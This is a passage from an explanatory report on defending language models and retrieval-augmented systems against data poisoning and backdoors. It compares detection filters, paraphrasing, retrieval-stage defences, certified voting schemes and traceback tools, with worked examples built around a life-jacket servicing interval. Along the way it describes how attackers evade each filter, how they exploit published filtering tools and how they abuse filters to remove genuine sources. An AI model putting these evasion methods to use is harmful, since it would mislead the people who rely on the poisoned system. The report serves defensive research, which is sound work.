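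*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes a more detailed test, which splits each retrieved text in two and measures the perplexity of each part. The test flags the text as suspicious if either part has unusually high perplexity, or if the difference between the two falls outside the range for clean samples. This can detect gibberish attached to a fluent paragraph, but not a poisoned passage that is fluent throughout.

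A perplexity filter can do more harm than good when poisoned text is fluent. In the deep-research tests by Zhang and colleagues, planted snippets had lower perplexity than real user posts, so a filter that discarded high-perplexity text would have removed real posts and kept the planted ones.

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) found that reversing the filter, so that it discards text that is too easy to predict, would penalise the most reliable genuine passages in a collection of financial texts. On Natural Questions, the planted documents had a mean perplexity of 12.2 (standard deviation 2.1), while the genuine documents had a mean of 29.0 (standard deviation 101.1). Because the genuine documents varied so widely, any threshold that caught the planted ones would also have flagged many genuine ones.

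The results for fine-tuning data are similar. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) examined poisoned training data that an attacker offers developers as a way to improve their benchmark scores. A perplexity filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one task and none in the other two, while wrongly flagging fewer than 5% of clean examples. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) tested poisoned examples of step-by-step reasoning. A filtering threshold that removed 15% of them also removed 18% of the clean examples.

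The false servicing interval for the life jacket shows why such text is hard to detect. Suppose a model gives "three" a probability of 0.4 at that point in a 40-token passage and "ten" a probability of 0.1, and the other tokens are equally predictable in both versions. Changing the word multiplies the passage's perplexity by

4^(1/40) ≈ 1.035

If the original perplexity was 20, the false version has a perplexity of 20.7. Ordinary differences in writing style are much larger than that.

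### Outliers inside a model

Other checks examine a model's *internal representations*, the lists of numbers it computes while processing an input. Researchers first developed them for image classifiers. In 2018 Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry showed that backdoored images often leave a *spectral signature*. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of other objects to the training data, each with a small trigger and the false label "life jacket". The classifier learns to rely on the trigger, and the trigger then shifts the representations of those pictures in the same direction.

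The defender takes all the images with that label and finds the direction v in which their representations vary most. Each image gets the score

((h − m) · v)²

where h is its representation and m is the average for the label. As a simplified example, suppose 95 clean images lie at 0 along this direction and five poisoned ones at 10. The average is 0.5, so each clean image scores 0.25 and each poisoned one 90.25. The defender removes the highest-scoring images and trains the classifier again.

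*Activation clustering*, which Bryant Chen and colleagues proposed the same year, divides the representations for each label into two groups. A group that is unusually small or clearly separate may be the poison. Later methods, such as SPECTRE in 2021, use more robust statistics to find weaker signatures. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that attackers can make poisoned images harder to separate from clean ones by also including some images that have the trigger but keep their correct labels.

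These methods don't transfer easily to pretraining. Web text has no labels to divide it into classes, and the developer would have to train a model on the poison before examining its representations. A false claim without a trigger might not produce an unusual representation.

Newer detectors for text learn what is normal in a dataset and flag whatever departs from it. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three of them on examples that a malicious contributor adds to a company's fine-tuning data to extract its private data later. About 2% of the examples were poisoned, and the researchers set each detector to flag 2%. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which looked like ordinary, relevant training data and contained nothing openly harmful.

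*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* also reports a test based on training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts an example. The test relied on poisoned examples having a high loss, but after two passes through the data their loss was lower than that of almost all the clean examples. This is probably because a backdoor is a simple pattern that a model learns quickly. Looking for unusually *low* loss would have worked well here, though an attacker who anticipated this check could make the pattern less regular.

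### Asking a language model to judge

A developer can also have a language model read each document and decide whether it is poisoned. In retrieval, this can add relatively few model calls. Zhang and colleagues calculated that screening every piece of user-written content would increase the number of calls made by three open deep-research agents by 7% to 11%.

So far, such judges have done poorly against fluent poison. In *MIRAGE*, GPT-4o mini misclassified planted documents as safe. The language-model judge in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* also largely failed, although its instructions covered safety, privacy and relevance to the task. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so newer models may do better. But without an outside source, any model can check a claim only against what it learned in training, which may not include details such as the servicing interval for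 a particular life jacket.

### Rare poison and false alarms

Even a very accurate filter performs poorly when poison is rare. Suppose a corpus contains 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. At 1,000 tokens per document, it would have about as much text as Souly and colleagues used for their largest model. Suppose also that a filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

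| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | about 248 | 2 or 3 |
| Clean | 2.6 million | 257.4 million |

Only about one flagged document in 10,500 is poisoned. In general, if π is the share of poisoned documents, t the share of them that the filter catches and f the share of clean documents that it wrongly flags, the share of flagged documents that are poisoned is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag only about one clean document in a million.

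Reading all the flagged documents at one minute each would take one person about 22 years of full-time work. The developer could instead discard them unread. Losing 1% of a web corpus is usually acceptable, since pipelines already throw away most pages. The loss matters more if the false alarms are concentrated in one kind of text, such as forum posts about an obscure subject, because the model could then learn much less about that subject.

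An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents to get through a filter that catches 99% of them can plant 25,000. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker who relies on website comments would then have to try about 19 million pages instead of 190,000, well above the million they consider feasible. But the detection rate holds only if the attacker can't adapt the poison to the filter. Graf and colleagues note that developers of open models publish their filtering tools, which lets attackers test text in advance.

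The same filter is much more useful on a small collection. In a store of 2,000 documents with five poisoned ones, it would flag about 25. One in five of those would be poisoned, and an employee could read all 25 in an afternoon.

### Rewriting the text

Rewriting avoids the false-alarm problem because the developer rewrites every document and doesn't have to identify the poison. The survival rates in this table come from Graf and colleagues' rewriting test, in which GPT-4o mini paraphrased each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The last column shows how many times more poisoned documents an attacker would need to make up for the losses.

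| What the attacker planted | Survived | Documents needed |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% | 1.5 times as many |
| The trigger in a backdoor for harmful answers | 6.7% | 15 times as many |
| A trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% | 83 times as many |
| An exact repetition of earlier text | 1.0% | 100 times as many |

An attacker would need about 21,000 documents to plant the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with 250. Rewriting would presumably be much less effective against the agent backdoors that Hu and colleagues wrote as plain prose.

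The 65.3% may understate how much rewriting weakens false claims. The claim survived in a question-and-answer format in only 34.3% of the documents, and claims without that format had no lasting effect on Graf and colleagues' largest model. But the team did not train a model on the rewritten documents, so the benefit is uncertain.

Paraphrasing has the same limits in retrieval. Pathmanathan and colleagues used Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to paraphrase documents before retrieval. This worked against optimised strings but failed against documents that contained the question or matched it in fluent prose.

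### Filters for retrieved passages

A retrieval system can check only the passages it finds for each question, so it can use slower tests than a training pipeline can. Several defences from 2025 and 2026 check these passages for different signs of poisoning, such as similarity that comes from a small part of a document, a passage with unusual influence on the answer, or a suspicious group of passages.

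RAGPart and RAGMask, both by Pathmanathan and colleagues, look for similarity that comes from a small part of a document. RAGPart divides each document into fragments, typically five, and embeds them separately. It then averages the embeddings in every combination of a fixed number of fragments. Choosing three of five, for example, gives ten combinations and therefore ten ranked lists, and the system keeps the documents that appear most often. Averaging reduces the influence of a string planted in one fragment.

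RAGMask hides a few tokens of a retrieved document at a time and recalculates the document's similarity to the question. If the similarity falls by more than a threshold δ, it deletes those tokens. It then reranks the shortened documents.

Both methods also miss some genuine documents, because a document's relevance often depends on a few important words. Without a defence, the four retrievers in the study found at least one correct document for an average of 74% of test questions from Natural Questions. The average fell to 49% with RAGPart and 61% with RAGMask. Many users would notice this loss, although Pathmanathan and colleagues call it minimal.

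The threshold in RAGMask controls this trade-off. These results are for financial questions, with ten tokens hidden at a time:

| Threshold δ | Poisoned document retrieved | Correct document retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 49% | 74% |
| 0.05 | 28% | 73% |
| 0.01 | 7% | 66% |

The strictest setting prevents 88 poisoned retrievals per 100 attacked questions, but it also loses eight correct retrievals per 100 questions, attacked or not. If both errors are equally harmful, that setting is worthwhile only when attackers target more than about one question in 11. Operators of a medical system might accept the loss at a much lower rate of attack because a false answer could do more harm than a missing one.

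RAGuard, by Kumar and colleagues, measures a passage's influence on the answer. The model answers once with all the passages and once more without each of them. Each passage gets the score

(1 − s) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔH)

Here s is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and ΔH is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is removed. Suppose removing a planted passage changes the answer from "ten years" to "three years", with s = 0.6 and ΔH = 0.3. The passage's score is 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55. Removing the manual barely changes the answer and makes the model less certain, so the manual scores only 0.02. The system drops the passage with the highest score.

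If two planted passages both give "ten years", removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so the filter can miss both. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but have not measured it. They also tested the filter only on their own poisons, which had a success rate of about 10% or less. No test had more than 190 questions open to attack, so the filter had fewer than 20 successful attacks to stop in each.

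TRIS, by Bin Munir and colleagues, retrieves 50 passages and combines three tests. The first embeds the passages with a second model, divides them into three groups and keeps the largest. The second discards passages whose opening words closely match the question. The third asks a language model to answer from memory and discards passages that strongly contradict its answer. Because the third test is slow, the usual setup runs it only when the first two disagree.

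TRIS treats the largest group of passages as probably genuine, but *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats a large, closely matched group as probably coordinated. It retrieves ten passages, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by similarity. It then scores each group of at least three passages for suspicion, with higher scores for groups that are large, closely matched and relevant to the question, and discards the highest-scoring group. Either approach can be right, because agreement may come from several honest sources or from several copies of a lie.

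The next table compares the main results on Natural Questions. The tests of RAGPart and RAGMask used documents with the question added, and an attack succeeded if the system retrieved a poisoned document. The RAGuard test used false rewrites of correct passages, and the poison had to be retrieved, outrank the correct passage and mislead the model. The tests of TRIS and GuardRAG used the PoisonedRAG attack, which succeeded if the false answer appeared in the reply. Because the attacks and measures of success differ, the table can't be used to rank the defences.

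| Defence | Success without it | Success with it | Cost | Attacker who knew the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGPart | 71% | 1% | Correct document found for 49% of questions instead of 74% | Not tested |
| RAGMask | 71% | 6% | Correct document found for 61% of questions instead of 74% | Not tested |
| RAGuard | 7% to 10% | 0% | Six model calls instead of one | Not tested |
| TRIS | 67% | 3% | 74% of answers correct under attack, compared with 76% without an attack or defence | 15% to 32% |
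| GuardRAG, with Llama-2-13B | 80% | 2% | On HotpotQA, 72% of answers correct instead of 90% when genuine passages paraphrase one another | 23% on HotpotQA |

Attackers who know about a defence succeed much more often against it. TRIS's wording test alone reduced the success rate of the standard attack from 67% to 4%, but it removed almost nothing when the attacker paraphrased the question instead of copying it. This paraphrased attack succeeded 32% of the time against the first two tests, and 15% when the third test ran on every question. The third test also raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

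This attacker knew the design of TRIS but not its exact settings. Bin Munir and colleagues have not tested TRIS against an attacker who knows the second embedding model or the thresholds. They also found that an older defence, TrustRAG, did about as well as TRIS against reworded attacks once they switched on its optional language-model check, although that comparison used only 30 questions.

The attacker wrote 15 passages and used feedback from GuardRAG's filter to choose five that were less alike. The attack succeeded on 23% of HotpotQA questions with GuardRAG in place, compared with 77% without a defence. An attacker might also evade GuardRAG by planting only one or two passages, since it never discards a group that small.

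None of the retrieval tests above checks a claim against an outside source. Pathmanathan and colleagues say their defences can't stop a relevant but false document such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They argue that no defence at the retrieval stage could stop one, because retrievers measure only relevance.

### How attackers can abuse filters

A filter that discards suspicious documents gives attackers another way to remove genuine ones. Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to a system that was not under attack. GuardRAG treated them as coordinated poison and discarded an average of 3.6 passages per question, and the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 72%. Near-identical copies did no harm, because the deduplication step removed the duplicates first.

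An attacker could cause the same failure on purpose by planting four paraphrases of the life-jacket manual, all with the correct three-year interval. The filter might discard the paraphrases and the manual together, leaving the shop's assistant with no good source for an answer, even though every planted statement was true. If a false passage remained in the results, there would also be fewer correct passages to contradict it. Jiao and colleagues tested honest paraphrases rather than a deliberate attack, so the 18-point drop is only a rough guide to the damage an attack would do.

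Other filters have different weaknesses. TRIS keeps the largest group of passages, so an attacker could try to outnumber the genuine ones, although filling most of 50 places would take many documents. RAGuard is suspicious of a passage if removing it changes the answer, so it can discard a genuine passage that is the only one with an important fact. For example, a new safety notice that corrects several older pages could look suspicious.

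Filters on training data can be abused in a similar way. Many accept or reject whole pages, so an attacker might get the sailing club's page excluded by posting common spam phrases in its comments. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes showed that filters that learn from examples are also vulnerable.

Operators can reduce this risk by holding flagged documents for review instead of deleting them. TRIS's third test keeps any passage it can't assess. In a trial with ten questions about events too recent to be in the model's training data, it kept all 50 genuine documents. But this rule also lets through false claims about recent events, unless another filter catches them.

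### Where inspection works best

Inspection is most reliable when the operator has a trusted reference and the collection is small, covers a narrow subject and changes slowly. The sailing shop could extract every servicing interval from its documents and compare them with the manufacturers' manuals. A page that gave an interval of ten years instead of the manual's three would stand out, however fluent it was.

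A small dataset alone does not make poisoned content detectable by inspection. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, one example in 50 was poisoned, which is common enough to make human review practical, but the detectors found almost nothing. They had no trusted version to compare the examples with.

Inspection is easier when documents change slowly, because an employee needs to review only what is new. If the shop replaces 20 of its 2,000 documents a month, someone can compare each replacement with the previous version and see that "three" has become "ten". For web crawls, Graf and colleagues similarly suggest comparing successive snapshots and treating pages with new user-written content as riskier. They also suggest filtering comments separately from the main text, or removing them, and giving less weight to sites where anyone can post without an account. These measures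 would discard some useful discussion, but they don't require a filter to detect false claims.

A trusted reference can also be out of date. If the manufacturer shortens the interval to two years, a comparison with the old manual would flag the new notice even though it is correct. Someone would have to confirm the change with the manufacturer before updating the reference, and until then the assistant might keep giving the old answer.

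## Can a system tolerate some poisoned content?

A system can tolerate a few poisoned items if it combines many separate judgements and each item can affect only one of them. The operator doesn't need to know which items are bad. Some of these methods are *certified defences*, which come with a proof that the output cannot change while the number of poisoned items stays under a stated bound. These defences usefully protect small image classifiers, and retrieval systems when one passage in ten is bad. They are impractical for training large language models, and voting among the judgements doesn't help once the bad items outnumber the good ones.

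### Training many models and taking a vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split a classifier's training data into k parts that don't overlap and train a separate model on each. Every model then votes on each new image, and the label with the most votes wins. Ties go to the label that comes first in the list of labels.

A hash function assigns each training example to a part based only on the example itself, so an attacker who adds one example can't change which parts the others go to. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by k. They also fixed the order of the examples and the random seeds, so that a retrained model is exactly the same if its part of the data hasn't changed.

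Adding or removing one example therefore changes at most one model. At worst, that model moves its vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two votes. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result stays the same as long as the number of added or removed examples is no more than

(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 0 if the winner would also win a tie and 1 if it would lose one.

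Suppose 50 models classify a photograph, and 40 vote for "life jacket" and 10 for "rucksack". Fifteen poisoned examples could switch 15 votes to "rucksack" and produce a tie at 25 each. The tie goes to whichever label is listed first, so the result is safe against 15 changes if "life jacket" is first, but only 14 if "rucksack" is. Altering an existing example counts as two changes because it removes one version and adds another, possibly in a different part of the training data. The result is therefore safe against seven altered examples, whichever label is listed first.

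The proof covers every attack of that size, including ones nobody has invented yet. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data. But the proof doesn't show that the label is right, because 40 models can make the same mistake.

The method's main drawback is lower accuracy, since each model learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs. The last column shows how many changes to the training data the method could withstand while still labelling at least half of the test images correctly.

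| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Digits are easy enough to classify that even weak models produce a clear majority. On the photographs, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 reduced the guarantee because the models became so inaccurate that many votes were close.

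Levine and Feizi got much better results against an attacker who could change only the labels. Each model could then learn general features from all the images and needed only its own share of the labels. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.0% accurate, and for half the test images it could withstand 392 changed labels. This method would suit a company that took its own photographs and paid strangers to label them. Web text has no comparable part that the developer can trust.

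Later work has improved the method without removing the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets a larger guarantee by using each example to train several models according to a fixed plan. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, both methods with the most data-efficient learner are within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

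### Why voting does not scale to large language models

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. To guarantee the same output despite 250 added documents, a developer would need 501 separately trained models that all agreed, or 500 if the correct answer won ties. Any disagreement among the models would raise the number. If the attacker instead added comments to 250 pages already in the corpus, each page would count as two changes, and the developer would need 1,001 models.

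If Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens were divided among 501 models, each would train on 11.8 billion, about as many as Souly and colleagues used for their smallest model, which had 600 million parameters. Training need not cost more, because each document would still pass through only one model. But the developer would have 501 weak models instead of one strong one, and would need to run all of them for every answer.

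Software must also be able to count the answers in a vote. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but two language models can give the same answer in different words.

The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single document can take over a whole model. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, even 100 documents were not enough. If a developer split the corpus among five models, 250 scattered documents would put about 50 in each part, and perhaps none of the models would learn the backdoor. The attacker could then publish five times as many documents. An attacker who knew the hash function could manage with three times as many, by rewording each document until it landed in one of three chosen parts. Using five models might therefore force an attacker to publish several times as many documents, but the proof would guarantee protection against only two changes.

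### Answering from each passage separately

A retrieval system reads only a few passages for each question, so it is practical to process them separately. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called RobustRAG that does this. It normally retrieves ten passages and has the model answer the question once from each. A planted passage can then spoil only one of the ten answers.

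For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. A planted passage pushes the lowest-ranked genuine one out of the top ten, so the proof is based on the votes of the nine genuine passages that remain. The result is safe against one planted passage if the winner leads by more than one vote among those nine.

Free-text answers are harder to count, so one version of RobustRAG counts keywords:

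1. The model answers from each passage, or replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
2. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer.
3. It drops the keywords that appear in too few answers. If n passages produced an answer, the minimum is 0.2n or 3, whichever is smaller.
4. The model answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages.

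Suppose six passages say that a gas cylinder lasts three years, one planted passage says ten, and three don't mention it. Then n is 7 and the minimum is 1.4, so "ten years" is discarded because it appears only once. If a second planted passage replaces one of the three that don't mention it, the minimum rises to 1.6, but "ten years" now appears twice and is kept. The model then has to choose between the two intervals. An answer from a single planted passage can also be kept if only four genuine passages give an answer, because n is then 5 and the minimum is 1.

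Another version combines the passages while the model generates its answer. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities the model assigns when given each passage alone. No passage can add more than 1 to a token's total, which limits what an attacker can do. This version needs the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

To certify a question in the keyword version, the researchers work out every set of keywords that an attacker could cause to survive and check the model's answer for each. The question is certified only if every answer is correct. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, a Meta model, with the keyword version for free-text tasks.

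| Task | No defence, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | Certified against one planted passage in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| News questions, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| News questions, free answer | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies, score out of 100 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

Each test used only 100 questions or 50 biographies, so the small differences between the first two columns of figures could be due to chance. The score on biographies fell by almost ten points, probably because a list of keywords can't hold everything in a paragraph.

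A certified accuracy of 31% means the system answers 31 of the 100 questions correctly whatever the attacker writes in the planted passage. It often answers the others correctly too, but this isn't guaranteed. When Xiang and colleagues tried the PoisonedRAG attack with one planted passage, accuracy on Natural Questions was 55% with the defence and fell to 33% without it.

The guarantee disappears when five of the ten passages are bad. PoisonedRAG normally plants five passages for each question, so the certified figures apply to a much weaker attack. Xiang and colleagues argue that no system could answer reliably from the passages alone unless the useful ones outnumbered the malicious ones, because even a person couldn't. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system.

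Pathmanathan and colleagues consider such defences impractical because they need repeated calls to the model and many passages that each contain a complete answer. If the shop's assistant must find a jacket's model number in one document and that model's servicing interval in another, neither document can answer the question alone. Their own defence, RAGPart, also uses splitting and voting, but the guarantee no longer holds when it returns more than one document, as it normally does.

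### Keeping the largest consistent group

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) also answers from each passage separately, but it keeps the original passages instead of reducing them to keywords. A smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system selects the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two groups are the same size, it prefers the one with the higher-ranked passages. The main model then writes the final answer from the full text of that group.

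Suppose the sailing shop's system retrieves one planted passage, the manual, the club's page, the list of common questions and a review that gives no interval. The three honest passages that say "three years" form the largest group, so the system drops the planted one. If it instead retrieves three planted passages, the manual and the club's page, it keeps the planted passages and drops the manual.

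With a perfect contradiction checker, the method would remove the planted passages whenever they were a minority. For an imperfect checker, the proof covers attacks on up to a fifth of the passages and depends on two demanding conditions. Under those conditions, the chance of keeping a planted passage shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows.

One condition is that the checker's mistakes are independent. An attacker who finds wording that hides a contradiction with one honest answer can probably use it to hide contradictions with the others. The other condition limits how often the checker wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest answers. With m honest passages, this error rate must be below 1/(2m), which is 6.25% for eight passages and 3.1% for sixteen. The checker that Shen and colleagues used is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on a deliberately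 difficult one. These tests don't measure exactly the same error, but they give little assurance that the condition holds.

RobustRAG's proof is stronger in this respect, because it certifies individual questions against every possible planted passage and doesn't depend on a contradiction checker. But ReliabilityRAG was more accurate in practice. These results are for GPT-4o mini with ten passages, one of which was false in the attacks. The biography results are again scores out of 100.

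| Task | Defence | No attack | False passage ranked first | False passage ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | None | 77.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| | RobustRAG | 71.0% | 67.0% | 68.0% |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 76.0% | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Natural Questions | None | 66.6% | 58.6% | 63.6% |
| | RobustRAG | 60.4% | 58.0% | 58.8% |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 64.2% | 65.8% |
| Biographies | None | 81.0 | 75.2 | 72.9 |
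| | RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.9 | 64.8 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 79.3 | 79.9 |

Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG lost at most one point, while RobustRAG lost about 20 points on the biographies. Under attack, RobustRAG scored lower than the undefended system on both the biographies and Natural Questions, so the defence lowered the score more than the single false passage did. ReliabilityRAG was also fairly quick. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the typical time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

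An attacker may need fewer passages than these majority rules suggest. In the three question sets that Shen and colleagues used, only 19% to 31% of the passages retrieved through Google contained the correct answer word for word. If only two or three passages in ten are useful, three or four planted ones can outnumber them. Some of the other passages may give the answer in different words, so the share of useful passages is probably higher.

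A more recent defence, *PRA-RAG* (2026), certifies an upper limit on how far poisoned passages can shift the meaning of the combined material. This limit is hard to compare with certified accuracy, because a small shift in meaning could still change the answer. For example, "ten years" and "three years" are close in meaning by many automatic measures.

### Agreement between sources

People use the same idea informally when they check a claim against several sources. The value of the check depends on whether the sources are independent. Suppose each of three websites has a 10% chance of giving a particular false interval. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three give it is

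0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. If two of the sites copied the third, the chance is 10%, and the extra sites add nothing.

Honest people often copy one another. If ten other clubs copy a mistake from the sailing club's page, eleven websites repeat it, even though nobody meant to mislead. An attacker can produce the same agreement by controlling all eleven sites, or by changing the original page before the others copy it.

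Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared facts. Two pages that both contain "three years" may each have taken it from the manual, but if they also share a misprinted part number, they probably have a common origin. An attacker can avoid this test by varying the minor details and repeating only the false interval.

A detector can also mistake genuine agreement between passages for poisoning. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for the same influential words in several retrieved passages. It raised a false alarm on 13% of ordinary clean retrievals, but on 39% of clean retrievals in which at least three passages supported the correct answer. The second figure comes from only 17 questions, tested on three models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the detector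 can't distinguish honest from malicious agreement.

### Limiting each source's influence

An operator can make votes harder to manipulate by limiting each source to one vote, however many documents it publishes. For example, a developer using Deep Partition Aggregation could assign all of a website's pages to the same part of the training data, so that the site could affect only one model's vote. The guarantee would then cover a number of poisoned websites instead of a number of poisoned documents. In retrieval, the operator could likewise give each site one vote.

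If h honest sources give the correct answer and each source has one vote, an attacker needs h + 1 sources to win outright. If each costs c, the total is

(h + 1) × c

An attacker would need four domains to outnumber three honest websites, which would cost $40 at an illustrative $10 each. If the operator accepted only registered businesses and each fake one cost $2,000 to set up, the same attack would cost $8,000. The strength of a cap on influence therefore depends on how difficult the identity check makes it to create fake sources.

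Stricter definitions of a source also exclude more honest people. If every website counts as one source, thousands of knowledgeable Reddit users share a single vote, and an attacker's new blog also gets one. If only verified businesses count, sources are harder to fake, but a retired life-jacket technician with a personal website has no vote.

Operators can also give some sources more influence than others. Shen and colleagues do this in a version of ReliabilityRAG that reads 50 passages, each with 90% of the weight of the one ranked above it, so the first has about 10% of the total weight and the last about 0.06%. The system draws two passages at random according to weight and has the model answer from them. It repeats this 20 times, then looks for the largest consistent group of answers.

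If the planted passages have 10% of the weight between them, the chance that both passages in a draw are clean is

(1 − 0.1)² = 0.81

Shen and colleagues show that at least half of the 20 draws will then be clean with a probability of at least 97.9%.

This protects the system much better against a planted passage near the bottom of the results than against one at the top. In a test with planted instructions, the malicious passage was in the final selection for 61.4% of questions when it ranked first, 12.3% when it ranked 25th and 0.8% when it ranked 50th. The researchers argue that reaching the top is difficult because search engines have spent more than two decades resisting manipulation.

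However, an attacker can sometimes borrow a good reputation, for example by buying a lapsed domain that keeps its old links and standing, or by posting on a website that an AI search platform already favours. In a company's document store, a document's rank usually measures only its similarity to the question. Shen and colleagues accept that rank may not indicate reliability there, and suggest using other information about the documents.

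### Questions with only one source

Many questions have only one good source. For a newly released life jacket, it may be the manufacturer's manual. A single planted passage then ties the vote at one to one, so counting passages can't determine which is correct.

If the planted passage is the only one that answers the question, the other passages can't outvote it. RobustRAG's keyword method ignores replies of "I don't know", so if nine of ten passages produce that reply, only one reply counts. A keyword then needs a count of only 0.2 to be kept, and the false keyword has a count of 1. An operator could require at least two independent sources for every answer, but the assistant would then also refuse to answer when the genuine manual is the only source.

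Voting can also suppress a correct source without any attack. ReliabilityRAG would drop a manufacturer's notice of a new two-year interval if nine older pages still gave three years. Shen and colleagues note that some questions have several valid answers and no consistent majority. They suggest that future systems could detect such questions and either present each answer or ask the user a clarifying question.

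For servicing intervals, the shop can let a verified notice from the manufacturer override any number of other pages. For questions that nobody has authority to settle, the assistant can at least tell the customer when it found only one source.

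## How does recovery from poisoning differ from recovery from an outage?

A server recovers from a flood by working through its backlog. In the earlier example, a server that could answer 200 requests a second had 510,000 waiting after ten minutes. If the flood stops and normal traffic of 50 requests a second continues, the server clears the backlog in

510,000 / (200 − 50) = 3,400 seconds

or just under an hour. The documents were correct throughout, so nobody has to repair them.

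Poisoned content stays after the attacker has left. Suppose the sailing shop has saved the club's altered page, which gives the false ten-year interval. By the time a customer complains, that interval may be in several places.

| Where the false interval is | What it takes to remove it |
|---|---|
| The club's website | The owner corrects the page |
| The shop's document folder | An employee replaces the file |
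| The search index | Software deletes the passage and its embedding |
| Summaries, knowledge graphs and agents' notes | Someone finds and rebuilds everything derived from the page |
| Web archives and training datasets | Each holder removes the page from their own copy |
| A trained model's parameters | The developer alters or retrains the model |

Restarting the assistant does not remove the poisoned documents. The operator has to notice the wrong answer, trace it to those documents, find any other copies, delete them all, rebuild whatever the software made from them, and check that the answer is now right.

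### Tracing a wrong answer

Tracing usually starts with a complaint. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a system called RAGForensics that works from a question and the wrong answer a user reported, for example through a feedback button:

1. It retrieves the five passages most similar to the question.
2. It asks a language model whether each passage encourages the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
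3. It sets aside the passages that do and retrieves again from the rest.
4. It stops once it has found five passages that don't.

Repeating the search matters because an attacker may have planted more than five passages, and the remaining ones move up in the search results when the operator deletes the first ones. In tests with three attacks and three question sets, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. The operator then asks the question again, and if the wrong answer comes back, the researchers conclude that the model itself is at fault.

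RAGForensics can't trace attacks that cause random wrong answers. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) found that it also does badly when the planted text contains instructions to refuse. This is probably because those instructions also mislead the model that judges the passages. After the researchers deleted everything RAGForensics had flagged, blocker documents still worked on 55% to 89% of the test questions.

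The same paper's own system, RAGOrigin, reduced the success rate of each of the nine attacks tested to 1% or less. It takes passages in batches of five, in order of similarity to the question, and checks whether each batch reproduces the wrong answer. It stops when only half of the batches checked so far do. Each passage then gets a score based on its similarity to the question, how well it predicts the question's wording and how well it predicts the wrong answer. A clustering program splits the passages into two groups by score, and RAGOrigin treats the higher-scoring group as poisoned. Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight Nvidia A800 chips and cost at most $0.0004 in fees for an outside model. However, the clustering produces two groups even if no passage is poisoned, so the operator needs other evidence of an attack before deleting anything.

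Both systems flag whole passages, but the club's page has only one wrong number, so deleting the passage would also remove correct advice. In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) try to find the exact words responsible. Their system logs the passages and the full prompt behind each answer. When someone reports an error, it hides one passage at a time and has the model answer again, then does the same with sentences and phrases inside the most influential passage. In each round it tests at most five passages, five sentences and 12 phrases before narrowing down the best phrase.

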